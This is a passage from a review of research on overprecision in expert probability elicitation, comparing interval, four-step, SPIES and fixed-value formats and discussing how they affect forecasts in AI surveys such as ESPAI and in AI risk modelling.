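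AI researchers seem more like the IT professionals than the auditors. They know a lot about machine learning, but few of them forecast dates for a living, and those who do rarely find out whether a long-range forecast was right. They are probably better than the public at placing the middle of a range, but the studies give little reason to think their ranges are any less overprecise.

### Letting experts choose their confidence

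If people naturally give a range of a certain width, researchers can accept that range and ask how sure they are of it. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared two procedures. In the three-point procedure, the expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess, and the researcher sets in advance how likely the range should be to contain the truth. In the four-step procedure, the expert gives the same three numbers and then states how confident they are in the range.

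In two of the three studies, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public-health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the other, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier work, although the earlier studies had different participants and questions.

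Their direct comparison is better evidence, but not very precise. In the second and third studies, the four-step procedure reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-point procedure. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

Experts who choose their own confidence levels will choose different ones, so analysts have to convert the ranges before they can compare them. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*, which used the four-step procedure for such things as the number of dogs on boats from Indonesia, converted every range to 80%. The usual method stretches or shrinks each side in proportion:

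new low = best guess − (best guess − low) × 80/C,

where C is the expert's stated confidence in percent, and the high end works the same way. An expert who guesses 20 boats, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence, ends up with an 80% range of about 7 to 47.

This simple rule doesn't match the shape of most distributions. On a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% requires a range 1.52 times as wide, but the rule makes it only 1.33 times as wide, so the new range would contain only 74% of the expert's own probability. For an expert who was 95% sure, the supposed 80% range would instead contain 90%. The hit rates therefore depend partly on the conversion. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) also points out that the conversion adds a layer between the expert's answer and the score. The paper discusses a four-step survey about the Great Barrier Reef in which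 58 experts each answered 13 test questions, and shows by calculation that so few questions can't reliably identify which experts are well calibrated.

### The four steps in AI risk modelling

The four-step question reached AI research in 2025 through the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), in which experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and revise them privately before analysts combine them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much AI could help cybercriminals. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value.

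The lower limit of 50% on stated confidence could make some fitted distributions too narrow. People in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments were sometimes less than 50% confident in their own ranges, and an expert who felt 40% sure would have to enter 50%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the protocol in use. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each part of an attack, such as getting into a network, the experts gave all four numbers for AI systems at each of several levels of ability. A single ransomware scenario required 50 such sets from each expert, then a second round after an online workshop run by superforecasters. The process took weeks or months.

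The analysts fitted a curve to each expert's answers and drew random samples from one expert at a time. This is the same as averaging the experts' probabilities, so the combined forecast could look wide enough even if the fourth question had not widened the individual ranges.

Nobody can yet tell whether the protocol reduced overconfidence in AI risk modelling, because the quantities being estimated have no recorded true values. One example is the success rate of criminals using an AI system that can solve a certain task and nothing harder. The claim that the protocol helps rests on studies of epidemiologists, ecologists and other experts outside AI.

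The same team also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its instructions included the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident", which is similar to Alpert and Raiffa's plea to their subjects. The model's hit rate is also unknown because there are no true values to check its answers against.

Discussion may also affect how wide experts' ranges are. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to bays in New Zealand, experts gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. The study presents this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence. That is plausible, but wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow.

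Discussion can also lead experts to agree for the wrong reasons. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of AI and malware, divided a small panel into two groups. Seven experts completed all the questions, and the analysis left out two who had misunderstood them. One group came to believe that an AI able to solve hard hacking puzzles would help criminals a lot. The other decided that real attacks are too messy for that, and its members agreed closely with each other. If the study had used only the second group, readers could easily have mistaken its agreement for certainty. The study asked for single probabilities instead of ranges, so most of the uncertainty in its results came from disagreement between the groups and none came from the experts' own doubts.

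An organiser could also have one group of experts produce the ranges and another judge how likely each range is to contain the true value, an approach borrowed from Teigen and Jørgensen and from Winman and colleagues. The judges would have no stake in the ranges and so no reason to make them sound informative.

### Splitting up the future

Another remedy is to ask people to forecast one or more nearer dates before the distant one. For example, someone forecasting a price three years from now would first give ranges for next year and the year after. Jain and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments in *Unpacking the Future* and found that it made the final ranges wider and better calibrated. According to the paper, the participants included professionals.

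The effect appeared with different elicitation formats, and a single intermediate date was enough to produce a substantial benefit. Wider ranges are less informative, so calibration alone could overstate the improvement, but *Unpacking the Future* reports that overall performance improved even after accounting for the loss of informativeness.

One likely reason is that people don't widen their ranges enough for more distant dates. If a price moves randomly, the range for three years ahead should be about 1.7 times as wide as the range for one year. A person who sees only the three-year question may give a range that would suit one year. If they had to give a one-year range first, they would find it hard to give the same range for three years.

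The method suits questions about AI that ask for a quantity at a fixed date, such as a benchmark score or the cost of training a model in 2030. A survey could ask about 2027 and 2028 first. The method is harder to apply to when human-level AI will arrive, because the date is the unknown. ESPAI's fixed-year format comes close, but each answer is a probability, not a range. A closer equivalent would be to ask for the dates of intermediate milestones, such as the automation of AI research, before asking when machines will be able to do everything. Earlier questions may partly explain why ESPAI's dates for the full automation of labor are so late, so a survey that tried this would need to check whether the extra questions widened the ranges or only shifted them.

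## Does assigning probabilities to the whole range reduce overprecision?

Full-distribution questions make people consider the whole range of future dates, while asking for nearer dates first adds only a few points. SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) is a simple full-distribution method. In the experiments that introduced it, its intervals contained the truth much more often than ordinary ones did. But it isn't clear that using it makes people less sure of themselves, and some of the intervals' extra width seems to come from the bins the range is divided into.

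### From probabilities to an interval

The survey designer divides the whole range into bins, and the expert gives each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. A computer then works out an interval for whatever level of confidence the analyst wants. Suppose an AI expert answers a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) like this:

| Bin | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
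| 2027–2036 | 40% | 40% |
| 2037–2046 | 25% | 65% |
| 2047–2056 | 15% | 80% |
| 2057–2066 | 8% | 88% |
| 2067–2076 | 5% | 93% |
| Later or never | 7% | 100% |

The calculation starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until it reaches the target probability. If a whole bin would exceed the target, only part of it is added. An 80% interval covers the first three bins, from 2027 to 2056. A 90% interval also includes all of the fourth bin and two of the five percentage points in the fifth, so it ends in 2070. A 50% interval ends in 2040. The expert never has to think about what "90% confidence" means, and the analyst can change the confidence level later without asking the expert again.

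*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) uses this rule because it builds the interval from as few bins as possible. For a lopsided forecast, this interval differs from the one a survey would get by asking for the 10% and 90% dates. This expert's 10% date is in mid-2029 and the 90% date is at the end of 2070, so the 80% interval between them is about 41 years long instead of 30. A comparison of SPIES with another format has to use the same kind of interval for both.

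The open last bin is a bigger problem. Haran and colleagues asked about temperatures and counted the open bin at each end of the scale as 10°F wide. This matters little when hardly anyone expects extreme temperatures. With AI dates, the last bin can hold a lot of probability, and nobody knows how wide it is. A 95% interval for the expert above must include two of the seven points in "later or never". Counting that bin as one more decade puts the end of the interval in 2079. But if six of the seven points stand for "never", only 94% of the probability falls on any date, so no 95% interval exists.

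The calculation makes the interval far too narrow for people who expect a long wait. In ESPAI, the median fixed-year answer gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 50 years. With the bins above, that puts 90% in "later or never". If that bin is treated as a decade, the 80% interval is only about nine years long, from 2077 to 2085, even though the respondent has said almost nothing about the date. A survey about AI would need a separate bin for "never" and several bins for later dates. Otherwise it should report only that the 80% point lies beyond the end of the scale.

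### Higher hit rates from wider intervals

Haran and colleagues compared SPIES with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments. In the first, Pittsburgh residents used both formats to predict the city's high temperature a month ahead. In the second, online participants each used one format to predict the temperature in Washington, DC. In the third, people in Pittsburgh estimated when 16 US presidents were first elected, using ordinary intervals for eight and SPIES for the other eight.

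| Experiment | Participants | Hit rate, ordinary 90% intervals | Hit rate, 90% SPIES intervals | Average widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature | 103 | 74% | 88% | 24°F and 32°F |
| Washington temperature | 116 | 29% | 74% | SPIES: 25–45°F, depending on the bins |
| Election years | 334 | 54% | 77% | 18 and 36 years |

SPIES removed the overprecision only in the first experiment, where its hit rate of 88% was not significantly different from 90%. In the other two experiments, the hit rate was still 13 to 16 percentage points too low.

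The Pittsburgh participants also gave forecasts in a third format, with separate questions for the 5% and 95% points. The hit rate was again 74%, although the intervals averaged 33°F, slightly wider than those from SPIES. Eight people gave limits below 30°F or above 119°F, which raised the average width without adding many hits. SPIES intervals couldn't extend that far because of the assumed width of the open bins.

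The temperature experiments are weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest. All the Pittsburgh temperatures were between 67°F and 73°F, and all the Washington ones between 31°F and 40°F, so each experiment tested more than a hundred people on nearly the same outcome. The two Washington scales were also centred at about 35°F, so someone who had no idea of the answer but favoured the middle bins would have done well.

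Haran and colleagues recognised that the bins might hint at the answer. The election-year experiment addressed this because all participants, whatever their format, were told that the years ran from 1900 to 1999, and the right answers were scattered across the century. SPIES still had an advantage of 23 percentage points, which makes this experiment the best evidence for the method.

In all three experiments, the middles of the SPIES intervals were about as far from the truth as the middles of ordinary ones, so the higher hit rate came from greater width. In Pittsburgh, the SPIES intervals were 1.35 times as wide as the ordinary ones. A rough calculation with a bell curve suggests that stretching the ordinary intervals by that factor would raise their hit rate from 74% to 87%, almost exactly what SPIES achieved. For the election years, doubling the ordinary intervals would give about 86%,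 compared with 77% from SPIES. The calculation ignores differences between people, so the second comparison doesn't prove that stretching is better. An organiser who knew the right factor in advance could therefore have stretched the ordinary intervals instead of using bins. SPIES is useful in a new field because nobody knows the factor there, and SPIES widens intervals without it.

### Do people learn to give wider intervals?

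If SPIES makes people think more broadly, the effect might last after they go back to an ordinary question. In the election-year experiment, ordinary intervals averaged 16 years for people who gave them first and 21 years for people who had already answered eight questions with SPIES. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because the intervals didn't widen over eight questions in the same format. Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES had changed how people form their estimates, but they didn't report whether the wider intervals contained the truth more often.

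In the doctoral dissertation *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran examined this carry-over in three more experiments. Online participants saw 100 numbers on a screen for two seconds, then either gave a range that should contain 90% of the numbers or divided the numbers among ten bins. Each answer is easy to score because the researcher knows exactly what share of the numbers a range contains. However, the task is quite different from forecasting, since participants were describing something they had just seen.

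In a study with 155 participants, ordinary ranges contained the correct number about 64% of the time when people gave them first, and 76–79% of the time when people had used SPIES beforehand. The improvement was just as large when the second set of numbers was unrelated to the first, so people can't have been reusing what they remembered from the SPIES task.

In another experiment, with 142 people, practice with SPIES helped only when the practice numbers clustered in the middle of the scale. Later ranges then contained 78% of the new numbers, compared with 57% after practice with ordinary ranges. When the practice numbers were spread almost evenly, later ranges contained 64% after SPIES and 67% after ordinary ranges, which is no real difference. In the last experiment, 136 people all practised with SPIES on clustered numbers but saw them for different lengths of time. Later ranges contained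 78% of the numbers after a two-second view, 65% after half a second and 66% after eight seconds.

Haran proposes that SPIES works by creating doubt. People who remember a cluster of numbers have to judge bins in which they saw none, and this makes them less sure of what they know. On this account, people who saw the numbers for eight seconds know them too well to doubt themselves, while people who saw them for half a second remember too little for the bins to conflict with it. Haran acknowledges that the experiments didn't measure doubt.

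The practice answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people may have stayed close to the width they had recently used. The two-second group spread the clustered numbers so widely that their 90% SPIES intervals covered 84 of the 100 places on the scale, when about 36 would have been enough. They misjudged the share in each bin by an average of 10.1 percentage points, close to the 10.7 points that I calculate they would have got by putting 10% in every bin. The half-second and eight-second groups gave narrower practice answers, 74 and 68 places wide, and their later ranges were narrower too.

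Either way, the two-second group had the opposite of overprecision. SPIES made their answers far too wide for numbers that really were close together.

The carry-over effect is in doubt. Hu and Simmons (2023) couldn't reproduce it in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, using a test they considered cleaner than the election-year experiment.

### Wider intervals but more confidence

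Hu and Simmons also objected to the main comparison. An ordinary interval and a SPIES interval come from different tasks, so a difference in width may not reflect a difference in belief. Someone might put 2% on a bin only because it is on the screen, and a few such entries can make a 90% interval much wider.

They therefore asked everyone the same question about confidence. Participants predicted something, such as how many points a football team would score on Sunday or what percentage of other respondents preferred pizza to pasta. Some then spread 100% over the possible outcomes, while others gave an ordinary interval or did neither. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in their best guess and usually gave the probability that it was within five points of the truth. In one study they could also bet on it. (Some studies varied the order or the margin.)

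In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons usually found that people who built a distribution were more confident than people who didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite. Nine of the studies had a control group that gave only a best guess. In eight of these, people who built a distribution put a higher probability on being right, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and the difference was significant in five. In the remaining study there was no real difference. It didn't matter whether people made their best guess before or after filling in the bins.

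Building a distribution made participants more confident, which was unjustified because they were already overconfident. In the study with betting, football fans' guesses were within five points of the score 38% of the time, but the fans put the chance of this at 61% on average. Still, the effect of building a distribution was small compared with that 23-point gap.

Two studies of basketball scores looked for the cause. Only marking which bins might contain the score didn't significantly change people's confidence, but also assigning probabilities to the bins raised it by about five percentage points. Hu and Simmons think that allocating probability reassures people. Most participants put more than half of their probability on the three bins nearest their best guess, and could then easily conclude that the guess was a good one.

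These results seem to contradict those of Haran and colleagues because the two teams measured different parts of a forecast. Suppose two people both predict that a team will score 24 points, and both see a 60% chance of being within five points. The first puts the remaining 40% just outside that band, while the second spreads it as far out as 0 and 48. They are equally confident by Hu and Simmons's measure, but the second person's 90% interval is much wider. Filling in bins could therefore make people more confident in their best guess and also widen their intervals. Hu and Simmons found both effects. In most of the studies where they could compare widths, the intervals computed from the bins were wider than the ordinary ones.

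They argue that stated confidence is the better measure because it predicts behaviour. In the betting study, it had a correlation of about 0.28 with people's willingness to bet, while the width of their intervals had almost none (−0.05 for ordinary intervals and −0.11 for SPIES). But the bet was about being within five points, which depended on the middle of the forecast, so it's not surprising that the distance between the 5% and 95% points was a poor predictor of willingness to bet. Someone who wants to know how soon AI might automate most work needs the tails of the forecast.

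Hu and Simmons undermine the idea that SPIES works by making people doubt their best guess, but they haven't shown that SPIES intervals are worse calibrated.

Hu and Simmons also have some evidence that people assign probability to outcomes they don't consider possible. In the basketball studies, one group first marked the bins they thought were possible, then assigned probabilities across all the bins. More than 60% of this group put some probability on bins they hadn't marked. Hu and Simmons take this as a sign that the task pressures people to use more bins.

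That's plausible, but people may also have used "possible" loosely and then, when they had to give a number, realised that an unmarked score could happen. This would be the broader thinking Haran and colleagues had in mind, and it's what overprecise people ought to do. We could test this by comparing the probability people put on unmarked bins with how often the scores fell there, but the two studies covered only four games each, so their data would give a weak test.

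None of Hu and Simmons's participants were chosen for their expertise, and they say that their results can't show how experts would react.

### Too flat and too narrow at once

In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) question the common assumption that overprecision comes from distributions that are too narrow. They asked people about chance events with known probabilities. One of their devices was a quincunx, or Galton board, in which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs and lands in one of several slots. On average, people reported distributions that were too flat, with too little probability on the likely slots and too much on the unlikely ones.

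However, Soll and colleagues report that the same participants' confidence intervals were too narrow, and they offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They imagine someone estimating finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon who thinks five to six hours is the most likely range and gives it a 38% probability. In fact, 58% of the runners took between three and four hours, and only 8% took between five and six.

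The person's distribution is flatter than the real one, since its highest bin has 38% and the real one's highest bin has 58%. But the person is also badly overconfident, because they gave 38% to a bin with an 8% chance. As with commuting times, a forecast has to allow for ignorance as well as chance, so the distributions Moore and colleagues' participants gave could have been too flat for the Galton board and still not flat enough for how little the participants knew about it.

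People's distributions are sometimes too concentrated. Soll and colleagues had 594 people assign probabilities to bins for statistics about US cities. The answers were too concentrated for incomes, education and commuting times, but not concentrated enough for temperatures. Despite careful training and a bonus for accuracy, people overestimated the chance that the truth was in the bins they thought most likely by about 10 percentage points.

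The same experiment suggests that the spread of people's answers depends very little on what they know. Some participants were told the median, such as a city's median income. This made their answers more accurate, so narrower distributions would have been justified, but their distributions were almost exactly as concentrated as everyone else's.

Forecasts of human-level AI are an extreme version of the marathon problem. A runner's time varies around a peak that someone could look up, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to show where the peak should be, so almost all of an expert's uncertainty is about its location. Evidence that people overestimate the spread of Galton boards is therefore little reason to think that AI experts' ranges are wide enough.

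### The pull towards equal shares

The flat answers could also come partly from the bins. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a bias called partition dependence, in which people's probabilities depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

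A simple formula describes the pull. If an expert believes a bin deserves probability p, and the question has n bins, the stated probability is

s = w/n + (1 − w)p,

where w is the strength of the pull. With w = 0 the expert reports their belief exactly, and with w = 1 every bin gets the same share.

For the expert in the first table, the first decade should get a probability of 40%. If w is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, and the survey has six bins, the expert instead states 0.25/6 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 34%. The table shows how the whole forecast changes if the survey divides the years before 2047 differently and keeps the later bins the same.

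| Bins for 2027–2046 | Total number of bins | Stated chance before 2047 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull (the expert's belief) | – | 65% | 2027–2056 |
| Four bins of 5 years | 8 | 61% | 2027–2061 |
| Two bins of 10 years | 6 | 57% | 2027–2064 |
| One bin of 20 years | 5 | 54% | 2027–2066 |

In each case the pull makes the interval wider and the forecast later. An organiser could get earlier forecasts by dividing the near future more finely, even if the experts' views about AI stayed the same.

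The Washington temperature experiment is a partial test of this, because Haran and colleagues varied the bins. They used scales spanning 100°F and 200°F, each with 10 or 20 bins plus an open-ended bin at each end.

| Scale | Bin size | Average width of 90% SPIES interval | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100°F | 5°F | 25°F | 62% |
| 100°F | 10°F | 33°F | 81% |
| 200°F | 10°F | 34°F | 69% |
| 200°F | 20°F | 45°F | 83% |

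Every version had a higher hit rate than the ordinary intervals' 29%. Haran and colleagues found no significant effect of the bins on the hit rate, but each group had only 21 to 26 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Doubling the size of the bins clearly widened the intervals, by about a third on either scale.

People adjusted only partly for the number of bins. On average, they gave some probability to 4.2 bins when there were 10 and to 6.4 when there were 20. To cover the same temperature range, they would have needed to use about twice as many with 20 bins as with 10.

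Lengthening the temperature scale had no effect on the width of people's intervals when the bins stayed the same size. The longer scale added temperatures far outside anything Washington has recorded in February, and people seem to have ignored them. If people tended to spread probability evenly across all the bins, the longer scale should have produced wider intervals. This tendency probably applies only to bins that people take seriously. With AI dates, that might be nearly all of them, because few dates in the next century are as implausible as a February temperature of 130°F.

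Large bins also widen intervals through arithmetic alone. An expert might be nearly certain that HLMI will arrive between 2035 and 2038, with equal chances on either side of New Year 2037. They would put 50% in 2027–2036 and 50% in 2037–2046. The computer spreads the probability evenly within each bin, which produces a 90% interval 18 years long, even though the expert's belief spans only four years. The interval is wider because the bins are too coarse to record that belief, not because the expert thought more broadly or felt pressure from the task.

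A good part of the widening therefore seems to come from the bins, though the experiments don't show how much. SPIES could still be useful, because people's intervals are usually too narrow, and widening them for the wrong reason can bring them closer to the right width. But SPIES would also widen the forecasts of someone who knows the answer, as it did with the clustered numbers, and the amount of widening would depend on the choice of bins.

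An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking people the same questions with coarse, fine and irregular bins. If SPIES works by improving people's thinking, their intervals should be about equally wide with all three kinds of bins once the analyst adjusts for rounding.

### Full distributions in AI forecasting

Nobody appears to have tested SPIES on forecasts about AI, but full-distribution questions about AI are common. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people answer questions about dates by shaping a curve with sliders. They can leave some probability beyond the end of the displayed range, which handles late dates better than an open bin of assumed width. The sliders also avoid the rounding problem, although the displayed range may still influence where people put the curve.

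Some evidence suggests that drawing a distribution helps. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014), Goldstein and Rothschild compared a graphical method with standard questions about a distribution. The graphical answers were more accurate on ten measures, even after the researchers had cleaned up the standard answers as favourably as they could. Irrelevant details of presentation also seemed to matter less. But the study tested how well laypeople can describe a distribution, and it doesn't show whether experts' forecasts of AI would be wide enough.

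Other questions ask AI experts to spread probability over levels of benefit or harm. ESPAI's respondents divided 100% among five descriptions of HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. If their answers were pulled a quarter of the way toward an even split, a respondent who thought "extremely bad" was impossible would still give it 5%. This pull can't fully explain researchers' worries, since ESPAI's direct questions about extinction had no bins and still produced medians of 5% or 10%. But it does make small probabilities hard to interpret when a question divides them among several options.

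The problem gets worse as the outcomes become rarer. Suppose a survey has ten levels of harm, and the worst is a catastrophe that an expert thinks has a one-in-a-million chance. Even a 5% pull towards equal probabilities would raise the stated probability to about 1 in 200. Averaging many experts' forecasts wouldn't remove the error, because the forecasts are all pulled in the same direction. Organisers could check for it by randomly giving half of the experts a version that merges the worst levels into one, then comparing the total probability each group assigns to those levels.

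SPIES would be easy to test on AI questions that resolve soon, such as benchmark scores or company revenues six months ahead. Organisers would randomly assign experts either to give ordinary intervals or to assign probabilities to bins of different sizes, and would ask about many separate quantities. They would then score how wide the resulting intervals are and how often they contain the true value.

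## Do fixed probabilities or fixed values yield better distributions?

Most surveys of AI experts ask a few short questions with either the probabilities or the years fixed, rather than asking for a probability in every bin. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared fixing probabilities with fixing values since the 1970s, mostly on questions whose answers they could check.

Studies comparing the two formats have conflicting results. Students' distributions missed the truth far less often with fixed values, while trained scientists and engineers did about equally well with both formats. The largest recent study favours fixed probabilities, but for identifying good forecasters rather than for getting the width right. Van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, concluded from earlier reviews that different techniques produce different distributions and that the evidence on their merits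 was contradictory. None of these comparisons used dates decades away, so they can't show whether researchers' earlier or later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are nearer the truth, though some help explain why the dates differ.

### Fewer surprises with fixed values

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978) compared five groups of seven to nine students, who all answered questions about 20 quantities. Two groups had fixed probabilities and gave the values at five points of their cumulative distribution, from 1% to 99%. The other three groups had fixed values and might be asked, for example, how likely it was that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973.

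A true value below the 1% point or above the 99% point counts as a surprise. Surprises should make up 2% of true values, and half of all true values should fall between the 25% and 75% points.

| Format | How the question or answer expressed chance | Surprises | True values in the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Probabilities | 34% | 42% |
| Fixed probabilities | Odds | 24% | 53% |
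| Fixed values | Probabilities | 5% | 57% |
| Fixed values | Odds | 5% | 47% |
| Fixed values | Odds on a logarithmic scale | 20% | 31% |

Fixed values did much better in the tails, except with the logarithmic scale. The groups were tiny, but a second experiment found the same thing. Fujii, Seaver and Edwards (1977), in *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions*, tested 66 undergraduates on 18 percentages, such as the share of Californians who lived in Los Angeles County. About 33% of the true values were surprises with fixed probabilities, compared with 4–6% with fixed values and answers in odds.

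But fixed values did not improve the middle of the distribution. Only 26–32% of the true values fell in the middle half, compared with 35% for fixed probabilities.

Fujii and colleagues think a dislike of extreme answers could explain the difference in surprises. Suppose a student ought to be 99% sure that some percentage is below 90. If the survey asks for the 99% point, the student avoids a number as high as 90 and says 75, which makes the distribution too narrow. If the survey asks for the odds that the percentage is below 90, the student avoids odds as long as 99 to 1 and says 20 to 1, which makes the distribution wider. A surprise in the second format requires odds of at least 99 to 1 against the truth, so people who avoid such odds will almost never be surprised.

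So the low surprise rate doesn't prove that fixed values made the students more aware of their ignorance, because avoiding extreme answers narrows distributions when the probabilities are fixed and widens them when the values are fixed. The experiments also have limited relevance to ESPAI, because they measured surprises at the 1% and 99% points and ESPAI's questions don't go beyond 10% and 90%.

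Other early studies had mixed results. Pitz found in 1974 that 44 college students were worse calibrated with fixed probabilities. But among nine weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature, Murphy and Winkler found that the five who used fixed probabilities were better calibrated than the four who used intervals of fixed width. In the larger of the two experiments, 54% of the temperatures fell in the middle half of the forecast distributions. Fixed values can also produce tails that are too narrow. When Staël von Holstein had 28 people assign probabilities to preset ranges of temperature and rainfall, about 30% of the outcomes were surprises.

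### Small differences with training or practice

The advantage of fixed values disappeared in a study of people more like the experts AI surveys recruit. In *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992) tested scientists and engineers taking part in a formal assessment of the risks from nuclear power stations. After training in probability, the participants gave distributions for facts from an almanac.

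Hora and colleagues used bisection for fixed probabilities. The expert names a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way. Bisection gave slightly better calibration than fixed values. They say that the way end points of the distributions were obtained can explain why earlier studies strongly favoured fixed values. If so, an organiser who asks carefully about the extremes might get reasonable tails from either format. The researchers also found evidence that logarithmic scales may improve calibration, which would suit AI dates that range from a few years to a century away. However, a logarithmic scale for odds did badly in the student experiment, so it matters what the scale measures.

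*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) replaced direct questions with a series of choices. Participants chose between a bet on the unknown quantity and a bet on a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured part shows the chance of winning. One method fixed the wheel and varied the value of the quantity until the two bets seemed equally good, while the other fixed the value and varied the wheel.

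Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage. They gave more accurate and precise quantile estimates, and the answers were more often in a possible order. They were also a little faster to use, and most participants preferred them. An advantage this small is little reason to choose one format over the other for an AI survey if the formats also move the median date by a factor of two.

Budescu and Du (2007) had 63 accounting students use both formats. The students saw a year of prices for each of 40 unnamed stocks. They estimated the chance that each stock would be above $20 three months later, and gave 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for its price. Han and Budescu (2019) report in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* that the probabilities and the intervals were equally miscalibrated. The 50% intervals were too wide, the 70% intervals were about right and the 90%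 intervals were too narrow.

That pattern suggests that people pay more attention to confidence levels when they give several intervals for the same quantity. In the experiments where the requested confidence level hardly affected interval width, each person had seen only one level. ESPAI's fixed-probability format asks each respondent for three dates, which at least makes them think about how far apart the dates should be.

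Han and Budescu contrast this result with two older studies, by Juslin and colleagues and by Klayman and colleagues, which found intervals clearly worse than probabilities. In the Klayman study, overconfidence was 5% when people gave probabilities and 45% when they gave 90% intervals. Few studies compare the two formats directly, and Han and Budescu call those studies' conclusions inconsistent.

The 2016 AI survey cites Wallsten, Tidwell and colleagues on the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities. A later method from Wallsten's group approximates a whole distribution fairly efficiently, but that doesn't mean it is accurate. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on accuracy, and the experiments since then haven't provided any.

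### Preset values as anchors

A weakness of fixed values, which fixed probabilities avoid, is that somebody has to choose them. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) tested how much the choice matters by comparing preset bins with a method that elicits quantiles without mentioning probability.

Participants make several predictions of the same quantity, each with different penalties for error. Suppose a prediction costs a points for every unit it is too low and b points for every unit it is too high. Raising it by one unit saves a points if the truth is higher and costs b points if the truth is lower. The best prediction is therefore the value at which

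F = a/(a + b),

where F is the chance that the truth is no higher than the prediction. If guesses that are too low cost nine times as much as guesses that are too high, the best answer is the 90% quantile. With equal costs, it is the median. Someone who says a job will take "12 days, to be safe" is already reasoning like this. To stop caution about money from affecting the answers, the researchers paid in chances of winning a fixed prize.

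In a laboratory experiment with five different quantities, neither method was best on every measure. Point predictions were faster, seemed easier to participants, and agreed better with a decision they made afterwards. They were also more accurate once participants had received different amounts of information and so held different beliefs. New information improved point predictions more than it did binned answers. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that people who answered with bins stayed too close to the preset boundaries.

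A separate experiment supported this by changing the position and length of the bins. These changes strongly affected the average of the distributions people gave as well as the spread, which is another case of partition dependence. A list of years in an AI survey could have the same effect.

These results don't show that ESPAI's fixed-probability questions are better than its fixed-year ones. The fixed-probability questions ask for the number of years until a 90% chance, so they use the kind of probability language that Eyting and Schmidt removed.

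### Which format identifies good forecasters?

The largest comparison is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, presented at a 2024 conference by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The researchers recruited 1,147 members of the public online and gave them seven surveys, five of which asked them to predict quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate on a given day. The conference poster describes five sets of six questions, but a later abstract gives the total as 36.

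In the quantile format, participants gave values for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% points. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five preset bins. For the exchange rate, the bins ran from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95".

The researchers used three measures of how reliably each format separates good forecasters from bad ones, and quantiles did better on all three.

| Measure | Quantiles | Binned probabilities |
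|---|---|---|
| Consistency within a set of six questions (Cronbach's alpha) | .54 to .76 | .06 to .56 |
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth forecasting surveys | .58 | .26 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys explained by accuracy in the other three | 66% | 17% |

Cronbach's alpha is high when people who do well on some questions in a set also do well on the rest. It averages about .67 for quantile questions and .36 for binned questions. By the standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability, an organiser would need a little over 20 binned questions to rank people as reliably as six quantile questions do.

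The correlation of .58 seems to involve different questions, although it looks like a test-retest result. Each participant answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, but with the formats swapped, so the quantile questions in one survey became the binned questions in the other. The result is more impressive for this reason, because people's accuracy carried over to different questions.

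However, a test can find reliable differences between forecasters even when all of them are poorly calibrated. Suppose three forecasters' 90% intervals consistently contain the truth 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. A test could rank them perfectly, though all three would be badly overprecise. Conversely, three equally skilled and perfectly calibrated forecasters would show no reliable differences. Van Lenthe similarly notes that distributions can be stable over time without reflecting what a person knows, and can reflect what a person knows without matching events.

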